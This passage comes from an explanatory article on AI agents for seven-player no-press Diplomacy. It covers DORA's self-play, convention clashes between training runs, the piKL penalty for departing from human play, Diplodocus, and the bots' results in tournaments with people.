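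If each new version of the agent responds only to the one before it, training can go in circles, as it would in rock-paper-scissors. The researchers say they wanted to avoid such cycles, so they also tried forms of fictitious play, in which the agent responds to a mixture of its earlier versions. Bakhtin and colleagues (2022) describe the same work as an attempt to reduce drift from human conventions. Fictitious play could plausibly do that too, because the mixture includes the original imitation policy.

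The results suggest that the source of the candidate moves mattered more. In some runs, all the candidates came from the agent's latest policy, while in others half came from the original imitation policy. The table gives the average score of one agent against six DipNet imitation agents and against six agents drawn from all the finished training runs. An agent that played as well as its opponents would average 14.3%.

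| Source of candidate moves | Trained to respond to | Against six DipNets | Against six self-play agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest policy | Latest version | 14.3% | 16.0% |
| Latest policy | Mixture of versions | 13.2% | 17.4% |
| Half latest, half imitation | Latest version | 20.7% | 16.4% |
| Half latest, half imitation | Mixture of versions | 19.4% | 17.6% |

Adding human-like candidates raised the score against DipNets by about six points and hardly changed the score against self-play agents. Fictitious play slightly lowered the score against DipNets. Anthony and colleagues suggest that the human-like candidates kept their agents close to DipNet's style of play, so the agents could still play well in a group of DipNets. An agent whose candidates all came from the imitation policy scored even higher against DipNets, at 24.7%, but averaged only 9.6% against self-play agents.

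During training, the agents quickly overtook DipNet and then stopped improving against it, but their scores against a mixture of 15 finished self-play agents kept rising.

### How DORA learned without human games

DORA began with two networks whose settings were random. A value network estimates each player's final score from a position. A proposal network suggests moves for every player, so that the program needs to consider only a few of the possible ones. (A move here means a full set of orders for all of a player's units.)

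On each turn of a self-play game, the program draws 250 moves for each player from the proposal network and keeps up to 50 of the most likely. It then treats the turn as a small game in which each player chooses one move from their list and the value network scores the resulting position.

To find an equilibrium of this small game, Bakhtin and colleagues used regret matching, a method that plays the same turn over and over, 256 times in their training runs. After each round, player $i$'s regret for a move $a$ changes by

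$$v_i(a, a_{-i}) - \sum_{a'} \sigma_i(a')\, v_i(a', a_{-i})$$

Here $a_{-i}$ stands for the moves the other players have just made, and $v_i$ is the value of the result to player $i$. The first term is what $a$ would have earned against those moves, and the second is what the player's current policy $\sigma_i$ would have earned on average. In the next round, the player chooses each move that has positive regret with probability proportional to its regret. The program uses the average of the policies over all rounds as its approximate equilibrium.

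In the X and Y game, for example, both allies start by choosing at random. Suppose both choose Y. Against an ally who chose Y, Y earns 1, X earns 0 and a random choice earns 0.5 on average. The regret for Y is therefore 0.5 and the regret for X is −0.5, so both allies choose Y in every later round. If both had chosen X first, they would have chosen X in every later round instead.

A move that the proposal network never generates cannot enter the small game, however good it is. In one two-player game, the agent, playing France, had an army in Tyrolia that looked safe because none of the Austrian moves it considered could dislodge the army and cut off its retreat. Two of Austria's more than four million valid moves could do this, and human players found them quickly. DORA (Double Oracle Reinforcement learning for Action exploration) therefore also searches for new moves. It produces about 1,000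 variants of good moves from the current equilibrium by changing the orders of a few neighbouring units. If the best variant would beat the player's current policy by a clear enough margin, the program adds it to the list and computes the equilibrium again.

The players then move according to the equilibrium, except for some random moves that keep the games varied. The value network learns to predict the equilibrium's value, and the proposal network learns to suggest its moves. This feedback can turn a chance preference between two equally good plans into a convention, because the proposal network suggests the favoured plan more often and the value network learns to estimate the value of positions as if every player will follow it.

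DORA uses the same networks when it plays against strangers. It predicts the other six players' moves with its own proposal network and equilibrium calculation, so in effect it plans as if all seven players were DORA.

### Strength in the two-player game

In the France against Austria version, this method produced superhuman play. DORA played five strong players, ranked between 1st and 29th for this version on the site webDiplomacy, who could practise against it as much as they liked before the games that counted. DORA won all 13 of its games as Austria and averaged 73% in 13 games as France, the harder side, for an overall average of 87%.

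Luck could have affected that figure because there were only 26 games, so Bakhtin and colleagues corrected for some of the luck. DORA often chooses at random between several moves to avoid being predictable. After each turn, the researchers compared the estimated value of the move it chose with the average value of all the moves it could have chosen, given what the opponent did. They subtracted the difference from DORA's result. The 78% mentioned earlier is the corrected average.

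Searching for new moves raised the two-player agent's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, from 927 to 1,023, while a search that tried random legal moves raised it only to 956. DORA's method could therefore handle Diplomacy's enormous number of moves without human examples. For seven players, the researchers had to use a smaller network and less of the computationally demanding search, so the two-player result doesn't guarantee the same skill in the full game.

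### DORA at a table of seven

Bakhtin and colleagues compared four agents in the full no-press game. SearchBot, which Gray and colleagues built in 2020, runs regret matching on moves suggested by an imitation policy. HumanDNVI-NPU, described below, combines human data with most of DORA's training method. Each cell of the table gives the row agent's sum-of-squares score against six copies of the column agent.

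| One agent | Six DipNets | Six SearchBots | Six DORAs | Six HumanDNVI-NPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | – | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| SearchBot | 49.4% | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 22.8% | 11.0% | – | 2.2% |
| HumanDNVI-NPU | 45.6% | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

One DORA playing against six SearchBots scored 11.0%, below the 14.3% expected if all seven players were equally strong, while the SearchBots averaged 14.8%. One SearchBot playing against six DORAs scored 1.1%, while the DORAs averaged 16.5%.

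Each agent scored below the 14.3% average when the other filled the remaining six seats, and the lone SearchBot was almost wiped out. A difference in skill cannot explain both results, because the stronger agent should have scored above average against six copies of the weaker one. One would expect this pattern if the two agents followed different conventions.

The researchers then trained DORA again by the same method but with a different random seed, the number from which a program derives its random choices. The two versions should have been about equally skilled, but one copy of the first scored 7.5% against six copies of the second, and one copy of the second scored 3.2% against six copies of the first. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that the two runs reached different equilibria. Neither run had learned from people, so differences between human and machine play cannot explain these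 scores.

By contrast, Anthony and colleagues started every training run from imitation of human play. When one of their agents joined six from other runs of the same training method, its average score was between 12.7% and 14.4%, depending on the method. They scored games differently, but an agent playing as well as the other six would still average 14.3%. Starting from human play seems to have kept separate runs compatible, though the two projects' training methods also differ in other ways.

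Anthony and colleagues point out that a group of otherwise poor players would be hard to beat if they followed a fixed script and united against anyone who departed from it. A lone outsider's low score therefore doesn't prove that the other six play well. DORA's 22.8% against six DipNets is better evidence of general skill, because DORA was the outsider in those games.

The scores also do not prove that the six DORAs were in equilibrium. Regret matching is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but not in games with seven players. Bakhtin and colleagues infer the incompatibility from scores alone and do not identify which supports or formations clashed.

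Some of DORA's shortfall against SearchBots may still have come from weak play. An agent trained from scratch without the search for new moves scored 3.5% against six SearchBots, then 8.0% after a short period of further training with the search. Better moves helped even among unfamiliar players, so a stronger DORA might have scored above 11.0% without learning any human conventions.

### Starting from human games

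HumanDNVI-NPU was an attempt to combine self-play with human habits. The researchers trained its two networks first on human games, then with DORA's method, leaving out the search for new moves. The original human-trained network still supplied the suggested moves for the practice games throughout this second stage. A separate copy learned from the results, but the agent used that copy only in its test games.

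This agent scored 36.3% among six SearchBots, while a lone SearchBot among six of these agents scored 0.5%. Here, the new agent's much greater skill explains both results. Among six DORAs, however, it scored only 3.2%, and a lone DORA among six of the new agents scored 2.2%. Human data had led self-play to a solution that worked much better with human-like bots but was as incompatible with DORA's as SearchBot's had been.

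The agent's score against SearchBots fell with more training, from 36.3% after 50,000 updates to 34.3% after 100,000 and 28.4% after 300,000. The score was lower still when the researchers also let the learning copy suggest moves during training, at 20.5% after 100,000 updates and 18.6% after 300,000. Stopping early and excluding the learning copy's suggestions could only slow the drift, because nothing in the self-play reward kept the agent near its human starting point.

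Some departure from human play was useful, though. When the researchers went back to the original human-trained network to suggest moves in the test games, the score after 50,000 updates fell from 36.3% to 25.7%. An agent that suggests only human-like moves will miss some strong ones.

### Predicting human orders

A more direct way to compare bots with people is to show a bot positions from human games and check how often its most likely order for each unit matches the human player's. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that DORA matched 29.1% of human orders and HumanDNVI-NPU matched 37.8%.

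DipNet's results offer a rough comparison, although Paquette and colleagues used a different set of games. Their imitation agent matched 47.5% of human orders when it had to predict all of a player's orders by itself. (The 61.3% reported earlier is for predictions made given the player's preceding orders.) An untrained network that chose only among legal orders matched 6.4%. DORA's 29.1% is far above that, so self-play rediscovered part of human play without human data. This is expected, since the rules make some moves good for anybody.

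A low match rate is harmless in some games. Jacob and colleagues also tested three versions of KataGo, a Go program, ranging from strong amateur to superhuman. These versions matched about 35% to 43% of professional players' moves, at least ten percentage points less than imitation policies did. In Go, an unusual move that wins is a better move, because the player doesn't need the opponent to understand it. Part of DORA's disagreement with people may be harmless in the same way.

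The match rate therefore needs to be read alongside scores. Bakhtin and colleagues (2022) tracked both while retraining DORA and a version that started from human data. Both agents moved away from human play as training went on, and both did far worse against six human-like bots than an agent trained with a penalty for such departures. If their unusual orders had mostly been improvements, they should have scored better.

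### Human-like bots as substitutes for people

Almost all of this evidence comes from games between programs. SearchBot started from human data, but Jacob and colleagues found that the kind of search it uses makes a policy much worse at predicting what people do. DORA's 11.0% therefore measures how well it plays with SearchBots, whose play differs somewhat from people's.

DipNet only imitates human play, so its style should be closer to a person's, but it is a weak player. DORA scored well above average against six DipNets, though SearchBot scored more than twice as much against the same opponents. A bot can evidently do well among players whose habits it does not share if they make enough mistakes. Human experts make fewer mistakes than DipNet, and beginners may make more, so neither bot is a reliable guide to how DORA would do among people of mixed ability.

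Seating one bot with six copies of another also exaggerates the problem, because the copies agree with each other far more closely than six people would, which makes the game unusually hard for the outsider. In a later test with seats drawn at random from a varied population of bots, a retrained DORA averaged 13%, compared with 7% for the original SearchBot. The retrained DORA had a newer network design, so this is not a clean comparison, but it could clearly still compete against a mix of bots.

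People can also change how they treat an unfamiliar player during a game, while these bots do not learn from one turn to the next. A person might notice that a neighbour's odd support orders are friendly and start to cooperate, or decide the neighbour is unpredictable and organise an attack. Games against fixed bots cannot show which reaction is more common. When Bakhtin and colleagues entered DORA in a tournament with people, it averaged 13%, close to equal play and much better than the lone SearchBot did among six DORAs.

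## How a penalty for departing from human play works

HumanDNVI-NPU started from human games and then drifted away from them, because nothing in its reward discouraged it from doing so. In the same paper that measured how rarely DORA matched human orders, Jacob and colleagues described piKL, a planning method that subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward. The penalty grows as the agent's policy moves away from a model of human play.

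### The objective

In each position, piKL looks for the policy that gives player $i$ the highest value of

$$u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i)$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the player's own policy, $\pi_{-i}$ is the other players' policies, and $u_i$ is player $i$'s average reward when everyone follows these policies. The anchor policy $\tau_i$ is a fixed imitation policy. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and $\lambda$ (lambda) is the weight on the penalty. A large $\lambda$ keeps play close to the anchor, while a small one allows play to move further from it when that earns more reward.

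The KL divergence adds up a term for every possible move $a$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau) = \sum_a \pi(a) \ln \frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}$$

The logarithm compares how often the agent makes a move with how often the anchor does, and the sum weights each comparison by the agent's probability of making that move. The result is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. Natural logarithms give the result in nats. An agent that always makes a move people make 10% of the time is $\ln 10$, or about 2.3 nats, from the anchor. If people make the move 1% of the time, the distance is about 4.6 nats.

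The penalty depends only on how unusual a move is. The agent receives the same penalty for betraying an ally as for making a clumsy but harmless retreat if people do both equally often.

### A worked example

If the other players' policies are fixed, each move has a fixed average reward $Q(a)$, and the best policy has a simple form:

$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

The symbol $\propto$ means the right-hand side must be rescaled so that the probabilities add to 1. At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one move to another cannot raise the total, so $Q(a) - \lambda \ln(\pi(a)/\tau(a))$ must be the same for every move. Solving for $\pi(a)$ gives the formula. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula for language models.

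Suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10%, although A is worth 0.5 and B is worth 0.6. The formula multiplies the human odds of choosing B over A, 1 to 9, by $e^{0.1/\lambda}$.

| λ | Chance of B | Average reward | Distance from anchor (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 10% | 0.510 | 0 |
| 1 | 10.9% | 0.511 | 0.0005 |
| 0.1 | 23.2% | 0.523 | 0.07 |
| 0.01 | 99.96% | 0.600 | 2.3 |

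At $\lambda = 1$ the agent plays almost exactly as people do. At 0.1 it chooses B more than twice as often as they do but still usually plays A, the worse move. The two moves become equally likely at about 0.046, and at 0.01 the human preference has almost no effect. The change is abrupt because the reward difference appears in an exponent.

The effect of $\lambda$ depends on the scale of the rewards. If the rewards ran from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, a $\lambda$ of 10 would have the same effect as 0.1 does here. The formula also multiplies the anchor's probabilities, so a move with zero probability under the anchor stays at zero however high its reward.

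### Seven players at once

In a real game, each player's best policy depends on the other players' policies, so piKL has to work them all out together. It does this with a variant of hedge, an older method that plays the same turn over and over, like the regret matching used in DORA.

The program first draws up to 30 likely moves for each player from the imitation policy. Then it repeats a round 512 times. In each round every player picks a move at random according to its current policy. For each of a player's candidate moves, a value network estimates what the move would have earned against the moves the others have just picked. The program adds these estimates to a running average $Q^t(a)$ and computes the player's next policy. Bakhtin and colleagues, in their 2022 paper, write this step as

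$$\pi^{t}(a) \propto \exp\left\{\frac{Q^{t-1}(a) + \lambda \ln \tau(a)}{\kappa_{t-1} + \lambda}\right\}$$

The number $\kappa$ starts large and shrinks towards zero. While it is large, the policy stays close to uniform, so a few lucky early draws have less influence. Once it is close to zero, the expression becomes the formula for fixed opponents. In Jacob and colleagues' version, after the last round the agent plays the average of its policies over all the rounds.

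In the X and Y game from the first section, the penalty can determine which of the two plans the allies choose. Suppose both allies have an anchor policy that chooses X 90% of the time. At $\lambda = 0.2$, the penalised game has only one equilibrium, in which both choose X more than 99.9% of the time. The allies then follow the human convention more strictly than people do.

At $\lambda = 0.1$ this no longer holds. If one ally almost always chooses Y, the other earns nearly 1 by matching it, which outweighs the penalty for an unusual move. There is then a second equilibrium in which both choose Y more than 99.9% of the time, and the first few random draws can decide which equilibrium the program finds. A weak penalty therefore makes the human convention more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

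### How far the theorem lets an agent go

Jacob and colleagues prove a limit on the distance between the final policy and the anchor. After $T$ rounds, the average policy $\bar\pi_i$ satisfies

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i) \leq \frac{1}{\lambda}\left(\frac{R_i}{T} + D_i\right)$$

where $D_i$ is the range of possible rewards and $R_i$ is the player's total regret, meaning how much more it could have earned, after penalties, with the best single policy. With suitable settings, $R_i/T$ shrinks to zero as the rounds go on, which leaves a limit of $D_i/\lambda$.

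The player could have copied the anchor in every round and incurred no penalty. If its regret is negligible, its reward minus its penalty must therefore be at least as high as the reward from copying. Departing from the anchor cannot raise the reward by more than its whole range $D_i$, so the penalty cannot exceed $D_i$ either.

The limit is very loose. Sum-of-squares scores run from 0 to 1, so at $\lambda = 0.1$ the theorem allows a distance of 10 nats. An agent would reach that limit if it always made a move that people make about once in 22,000 times ($e^{10}$). At $\lambda = 0.0001$ the limit is 10,000 nats, which is no restriction in practice.

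Agents usually stay much closer to human play than this limit requires, because a single move rarely changes the expected result by the whole range. In the example with A and B, an agent can gain at most 0.09 by departing from human play, so the same reasoning limits the distance to 0.9 nats at $\lambda = 0.1$. The actual distance was 0.07. Whether a piKL agent resembles people therefore depends on the rewards it encounters, so researchers have to measure the resemblance.

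Another theorem limits how weak the policies that piKL settles on can be in a two-player zero-sum game. No player can gain more than $\lambda \ln(1/\tau_{\min})$ by leaving them, where $\tau_{\min}$ is the anchor's probability for its least likely move. Bakhtin and colleagues strengthen this result by showing that the policies converge to the only equilibrium of the penalised game. Neither result covers a game with seven players, or even one in which two allies choose between X and Y.

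### Prediction and strength in Jacob and colleagues' tests

Jacob and colleagues measured how human-like piKL was by how often its orders matched those of human players in 226 no-press Diplomacy games held out of training. They ran 700 games for each setting to measure strength, with one test agent against six copies of the imitation policy.

At $\lambda = 0.1$, piKL predicted human orders about as well as the imitation policy and scored about 20%, which is 1.4 times the 14.3% that a seventh copy of the imitation policy would average. At $\lambda = 0.001$, piKL beat unpenalised search on both measures, by about 5% in score and 6% in prediction. Some departure from human play made the agent stronger, but removing the penalty entirely made it slightly weaker against these human-like opponents than keeping a small one.

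The penalty made the agent only slightly stronger. In games with seats drawn at random from eight agents, piKL at $\lambda = 0.001$ averaged 32.9%. An agent with the same networks but ordinary regret matching averaged 31.3%, and the original SearchBot, which also used regret matching, averaged 13.4%. Most of the advance over SearchBot must have come from better networks. The penalty mainly made the agent's orders match human orders much more closely.

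Jacob and colleagues found a larger effect on prediction in chess and Go. The usual search method for these games, Monte Carlo tree search, uses a policy network to guide which lines of play it explores. When that network imitates people, the search behaves approximately as if it maximised reward minus a penalty for departing from human play. Adding the search to Maia, a chess program that imitates players of a given rating, raised its accuracy in predicting the moves of players rated 1900 to 1999 from 53.2% to 54.3%. With the same setting, Maia with search won 88% of its games against Maia without it. In Go, accuracy in predicting professional moves rose from 57.8% to 58.5%.

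The gain was larger for stronger chess players and tended to be larger in slower games. For players rated in the 1900s, it grew from 0.8 percentage points in three-minute games to about 2 points in fifteen-minute games with extra time for each move. Jacob and colleagues suggest that people with the skill and time to look ahead do something like a search, and that a network trained only to imitate their moves captures this poorly. In Diplomacy, piKL predicted human moves about as well as the imitation policy did, but not clearly better.

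### Modelling other players with a spread of λ

With a single $\lambda$, piKL assumes that every player balances habit and reward in the same way. This is unrealistic for a mixed group of people, and it forces the agent to play as it expects others to play. Bakhtin and colleagues removed both restrictions in DiL-piKL (distributional lambda piKL), which they used in an agent called Diplodocus.

In each round of the calculation, DiL-piKL draws a separate $\lambda$ for every player. For most of the game, Diplodocus draws it from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 with equal probability. A higher value represents a player who sticks more closely to typical human play and focuses less on getting the highest reward.

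The spread changes predictions most for bad moves. Suppose people make a certain blunder 10% of the time, and it is worth 0.3 less than the only alternative. With a single $\lambda$ of 0.01, piKL would predict the blunder less than once in a trillion turns. With $\lambda = 0.1$, it would predict the blunder about once in 180 turns. With the spread, it predicts the blunder about once in 730 turns, almost entirely because of the players with the highest $\lambda$. An agent that uses the spread therefore allows for occasional mistakes without relying on them.

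When the calculation is finished, Diplodocus chooses its own move with $\lambda = 0.0001$, so low that the penalty hardly affects the choice. An extra 0.001 of expected reward, a tenth of a percentage point of the final score, multiplies a move's odds by $e^{10}$, enough to overcome a human preference of 22,000 to 1. The human preference decides only between moves that are almost equally good.

Diplodocus can still follow human conventions, because it expects the other players to follow them. If it predicts that an ally will choose X 90% of the time, then X has an expected reward of 0.9 and Y only 0.1, so it chooses X. It will also abandon a human habit whenever it predicts a higher reward for doing so.

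Diplodocus uses higher $\lambda$ values on the first turn than on later ones. It models players with values from 0.01 to about 0.3 and plays at 0.01 itself. Bakhtin and colleagues chose these values to make its openings more varied and more like human ones.

### Self-play with a fixed anchor

The other extension, RL-DiL-piKL, applies the penalty during self-play training. Bakhtin and colleagues kept most of DORA's training loop, but they computed each turn's equilibrium with DiL-piKL instead of regret matching and started the value and proposal networks from human data. They left out DORA's search for new moves, which they found unnecessary once the human anchor supplied enough variety.

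The anchor was trained on about 46,000 webDiplomacy games, some with messages and some without, using only the moves of the higher-rated half of the players. "Human play" here therefore means the habits of better players on one website.

The anchor stays the same throughout training, so the program always measures departures from the original human policy. If the program occasionally replaced the anchor with the latest policy, small departures from each new anchor could add up to a large departure from the original.

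The researchers trained two versions, Diplodocus-Low and Diplodocus-High. In practice games, each player had a $\lambda$ of either 0.0001 or 0.1 for Low, and either 0.01 or 0.1 for High. The proposal network learned to predict players of both types, so in later games it could suggest familiar human moves as well as more profitable ones. The value network learned what positions are worth when fairly human-like players continue the game with fewer blunders than an imitation policy would make. A network trained on blunder-prone play would undervalue positions that a player can hold only with accurate defence.

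For comparison, Bakhtin and colleagues built BRBot (short for "best response"). They trained it by the same procedure, except that in every game one player sought only reward, with $\lambda = 0$, while the other six followed the imitation policy. Like the Deal or No Deal negotiators of 2017, BRBot could learn to rely on mistakes that the imitation policy makes more often than people do.

### Scores among other bots

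Bakhtin and colleagues first tested these agents in games with other programs. They put each agent into a fixed population of eight bots, filled all seven seats at random from that population, and scored the agent on 1,000 games in which it played. The standard error of each score was about one percentage point.

| Agent | How it trained | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with penalty, λ of 0.0001 or 0.1 | 29% |
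| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with penalty, λ of 0.01 or 0.1 | 28% |
| DNVI-NPU | Self-play from a human start, human-trained network suggests the practice moves | 20% |
| BRBot | Reward training against the imitation policy | 18% |
| DNVI | Self-play from a human start | 15% |
| HedgeBot | Human games only, then search without a penalty | 14% |
| DORA | Self-play from a random start | 13% |

DNVI-NPU is a retrained version of HumanDNVI-NPU from the last section. All seven agents used the same network design, so a better design cannot explain Diplodocus's lead. BRBot's score suggests that learning to beat an imitation policy is a poor substitute for learning to play among stronger human-like players.

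The choice of opponents may have favoured Diplodocus, however. Five of the eight bots in the population chose their moves with DiL-piKL, and one of those had also trained by penalised self-play. Diplodocus also uses DiL-piKL to predict other players, so it should have predicted these bots unusually well. Most of the population relied on networks trained only on human games, so it is a reasonable stand-in for human-like opponents, but an agent's lead over such bots could shrink against people.

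Another experiment separated the penalty's effect in training from its effect during play. When the researchers gave DiL-piKL search to an agent with networks trained only on human games, it scored barely higher than with ordinary hedge. The same search greatly improved agents that had trained with DiL-piKL. The penalty thus helped mainly by changing what the networks learned.

The researchers used the same search settings for every agent's test games in the training comparison where DORA and DNVI drifted from human play. Diplodocus-High's score against six HedgeBots rose substantially, while its accuracy in predicting human orders stayed high.

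The researchers measured this accuracy on the proposal network alone, before any search. In Diplodocus-High, that network had learned to predict players with a $\lambda$ of 0.01 or 0.1, whereas the finished agent searches and then plays at 0.0001. The curve therefore shows that Diplodocus kept a good model of human play during training, but not how often the agent chose the moves a person would have made.

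### Later uses in Diplomacy and language models

In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) used piKL to produce training targets for a language model. They had DipNet play no-press games and ran piKL on the positions, with DipNet as the anchor, to estimate the value of each move. They then trained the language model to reproduce the policy that piKL's formula gives for those values.

A language model cannot easily choose among more than $10^{20}$ combinations of orders, so DipLLM writes one unit's order at a time. Xu and colleagues score each order by combining the values and human probabilities of all the ways to complete the remaining orders. They prove that choosing orders one by one with these scores gives each combination the same probability as choosing the whole combination at once.

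In games among five kinds of bot, all playing without search, average scores were 23.0% for DipLLM, 20.8% for Cicero, 5.7% for DORA and 1.8% for DipNet. DipLLM used about 1.5% as much training data as Cicero. This is an estimate based on computing hardware, because Cicero's developers did not publish a figure. DipLLM also scored above an equal share against six Cicero agents that did use search. These results measure strength in games without messages. Xu and colleagues did not test DipLLM with people or measure how human-like its orders were, so it is unclear how much of the anchor's influence remained after training.

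Developers of large language models use the same kind of penalty when they train a model on people's ratings of its answers. The anchor is then an earlier version of the model, and the penalty prevents drift from it, as *Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent* (2026) explains. This anchor need not predict what any partner will do.

*Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested whether closeness to a partner is enough for good teamwork. The researchers trained a "senior" language model by reward, with a penalty for departing from a weaker "junior" model, then measured how accurately the two solved problems when one handed over to the other. With a penalty weight of 0.001, accuracy after handovers was no better than without the method. With a weight of 0.1, the senior's text was more predictable to the junior than in any other version tested,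 but the senior's own accuracy fell by more than five percentage points and accuracy after handovers was the lowest of all.

The penalised senior earned its rewards by answering alone, so training never rewarded it for leaving work that the junior could finish. The study's own method has the two models write answers together and share the reward. Diplodocus resembles that method in one respect, since its reward in every practice game depended on how the human-like players around it responded.

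### Driving in simulation

Driving has conventions that reward alone does not settle, such as which side of the road to use or who goes first at a junction. A programmer can write some of them into the reward, but this takes many terms and a lot of tuning. *SPACeR* (2025) instead trains simulated drivers by self-play with a KL penalty for departing from a large model of human driving. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) uses penalised self-play to adapt an anchor trained in one city to another city, where the researchers have no recordings of human drivers.

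Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, asked how much human data the anchor needs. Their reward was simply plus 1 for reaching the destination and minus 1 for a collision or for leaving the road. They trained anchors on between 10 minutes and 30 hours of recorded driving, then ran self-play for the equivalent of about 63 years on the road. They cite piKL and Diplodocus as forerunners.

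In the tests, each policy controlled one simulated car among recorded human traffic. Without a penalty, the car caused a collision in 2.1% of scenarios. The rate fell to 1.4% with an anchor trained on 10 minutes of driving, 0.7% with 30 minutes, and 0.6% with 3 hours. With the 10-minute anchor, however, the car completed its task less often than it did without a penalty. The penalised cars kept greater distances and gave way more at junctions. They took 64 time steps on average to finish a scenario, compared with 38 for the unpenalised cars, which rushed because their training discounted later rewards.

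The penalty also made the car leave the road more often, in 1.4% of scenarios with the 30-minute anchor, up from 0.6%. More human-like driving was not always safer. The best imitation model, trained on 52 days of driving, scored 0.755 on a standard measure of realism, compared with 0.725 for the penalised car and 0.680 for the unpenalised car, but it caused collisions in 1.6% of scenarios, more than twice the penalised car's rate.

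Cornelisse and colleagues, like the study of new cities, measure the divergence in the opposite direction from piKL, as $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau \,\|\, \pi)$. The piKL version mainly discourages putting high probability on a move that people rarely make, while the reversed version discourages dropping a move that people often make. In the example with A and B at $\lambda = 0.01$, piKL cuts A to 0.04%, whereas the reversed penalty leaves it at about 9%. Jacob and colleagues report that the exact form mattered little in their experiments, but the difference can be large when the penalty is weak.

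The recorded drivers in these tests follow their original paths whatever the simulated car does. They cannot brake for it, wave it through or take advantage of its caution, so Cornelisse and colleagues leave open how well the results would carry over to real roads.

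## The Diplomacy bots in games with people

Researchers at Facebook, later Meta, ran two large tests of bots playing seven-player no-press Diplomacy with people. They tested SearchBot in 2020, and DORA, BRBot and both versions of Diplodocus in a tournament in early 2022.

### SearchBot on webDiplomacy

Gray and colleagues report that SearchBot scored an average of 26.6%, with a standard error of 3.2 percentage points, in 116 anonymous games on the website webDiplomacy. It won 16 games outright, shared a draw in 43 and lost 57. It ranked 17th among 901 no-press players under the site's rating system, which accounts for opponents' strength. The researchers fixed bugs and updated the model during the three months of testing, so these figures cover several versions of the bot.

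Two experts also played the bots to look for weaknesses. They were Doug Moore and Marvin Fried, who had finished first and second at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention. In each game, one expert played against six copies of the same bot, and each bot was tested in 35 games. The experts' average score was 39.1% against DipNet, 22.5% against SearchBot's imitation policy without search, and 5.7% against SearchBot, which they faced last. They scored against SearchBot only as France, which they played in five of the 35 games.

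This result may be partly due to the trouble any lone player has against six copies of one bot. A program trained to exploit a simplified copy of SearchBot scored at least 42% against that copy, though SearchBot itself is probably harder to exploit.

SearchBot cooperated worst in endgames. When one player was close to winning, SearchBot sometimes kept attacking the players whose help it needed to stop the leader. Andrew Goff, a three-time world champion, reviewed seven of its games. He gave one 2 out of 10 because SearchBot, playing France, kept attacking Germany when it should have turned to help Italy, and another player won. He gave a game that SearchBot played as England 10 out of 10.

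Gray and colleagues found that in some endgame positions none of the moves SearchBot considered could stop the leader. They also suggest that its network is bad at predicting how players will react to an attack because it receives only the board and the most recent orders.

SearchBot did well in games with people, though it had no penalty for departing from human play. A bot evidently doesn't need such a penalty to do well among people, at least when it chooses from moves that people make.

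### How the tournament worked

Bakhtin and colleagues entered four agents in the 200-game tournament. Besides the two versions of Diplodocus, they tested DORA, which had learned without human games, and BRBot, which had learned to beat an imitation policy. Each agent played 50 games as the only bot against six human players.

The 62 human participants ranged from beginners to experts. They knew that every game included a bot, but all players were anonymous, so nobody knew which player was the bot. The researchers feared that people would otherwise gang up on the bot because it was an easy first target to agree on.

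Players had five minutes per turn. From 1909 in the game's calendar, each game had a 20% chance of ending each year, rising to 40% from 1913. This kept games to a few hours and meant players couldn't plan a betrayal for the last turn, because they didn't know which turn that would be. The agents had trained under the same rule. The contractor that ran the tournament misapplied the rule in many of the first 80 or so games, ending them too early.

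The sign-up notice, *Paid Tournament Through Meta, Signups Open*, offered roughly \$15 an hour. Paying for time instead of results gave players less reason to collude. The tournament page on webDiplomacy added \$10 for each game a player played to the end. Players still had some reason to play well, because the organisers promised a public ranking and hourly pay stopped once a player was out of the game.

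### Scores and ranks

The table shows the four agents and two of the highest-rated people. The ranking covers the 39 people and four agents who played at least five games. It uses an Elo rating that adjusts for the strength of a player's opponents and the powers the player was assigned.

| Player | Rank | Average score | Standard error | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% | 4 points | 50 |
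| Highest-rated person | 2 | 25% | 6 points | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% | 4 points | 50 |
| Person ranked fifth | 5 | 22% | 3 points | 57 |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% | 4 points | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | 13% | 3 points | 50 |

DORA's 13% of the points is close to the 14.3% expected from equal play, and the difference is well within the margin of error. The six people in its games averaged 14.5% each, so by points DORA was a middling player. It did worse in the ranking, where 28 of the 39 people rated higher, but the ranking leaves out 23 people who played fewer than five games, some of whom may have been weak.

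The 14-point gap between Diplodocus-High and DORA is nearly three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap between Diplodocus-High and BRBot is only 4 points, with a standard error of almost 6. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the tournament does not clearly separate Diplodocus from BRBot or prove that Diplodocus plays better than the best people. Two people had higher averages than either version of Diplodocus, but one played two games and the other only one.

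The tournament is weak evidence that the penalty helped. Diplodocus had both human data and the penalty, while DORA had neither, so comparing their scores cannot separate the effects of the two. BRBot is a closer comparison because it started from human data and then sought only reward, but its score was too close to Diplodocus's to establish which agent was stronger. The researchers did not enter any agent that started from human data and then trained by self-play without a penalty. The earlier tests among bots are better evidence, because Diplodocus clearly outscored BRBot and agents of that kind in them.

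Those tests ranked the four agents in nearly the same order as the tournament did. But they predicted SearchBot's results with people poorly, since it scored well below DORA among bots but about twice as high as DORA among people. The two tests with people are only roughly comparable, because they had different players and most of SearchBot's games allowed a day for each turn.

### The experts on DORA

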